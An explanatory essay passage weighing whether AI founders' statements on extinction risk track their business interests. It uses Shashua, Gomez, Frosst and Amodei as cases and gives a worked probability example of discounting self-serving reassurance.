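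Shashua has made no known statement on extinction, so his case shows little about whether views on it follow business interests. His most telling remark, made to TIME, is that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee that a superintelligence will share human values. Someone raising money to build a superintelligence would find it more convenient to say that the problem was solved.

### What a motive can show

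A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false. Cohere would profit if everyone believed that AI will never take over, whether or not it was true.

A business motive does affect how much weight someone's word alone deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and an independent expert then says it doesn't. If such an expert would say so 90% of the time when the danger is small and 30% when it is grave, the reader should lower the estimate to about 4%. Now suppose the speaker instead runs a company whose customers want to hear that AI is safe, and would say so 90% of the time when the danger is small and 80% when it is grave. The estimate should then fall only to about 9%. This self-serving reassurance is weak evidence of safety, but it gives the reader no reason to raise the estimate.

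A founder's business interest matters most when he offers only an opinion. "I just don't think it's true," Gomez said at Collision. Because he helped invent the transformer, his opinion would deserve considerable weight if he ran a university laboratory. It deserves less because he is the chief executive of Cohere, just as a bare estimate of a danger from Amodei would deserve less because he is the chief executive of Anthropic. Frosst's business interest is no reason to give less weight to his argument that language models have limits, because anyone can test it against what the models go on to do.

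By the same reasoning, a founder's claim should carry more weight when it is bad for business. Gomez says that AI may put more people out of work than earlier machines did. He is describing a drawback of his own product and has little to gain from exaggerating it.
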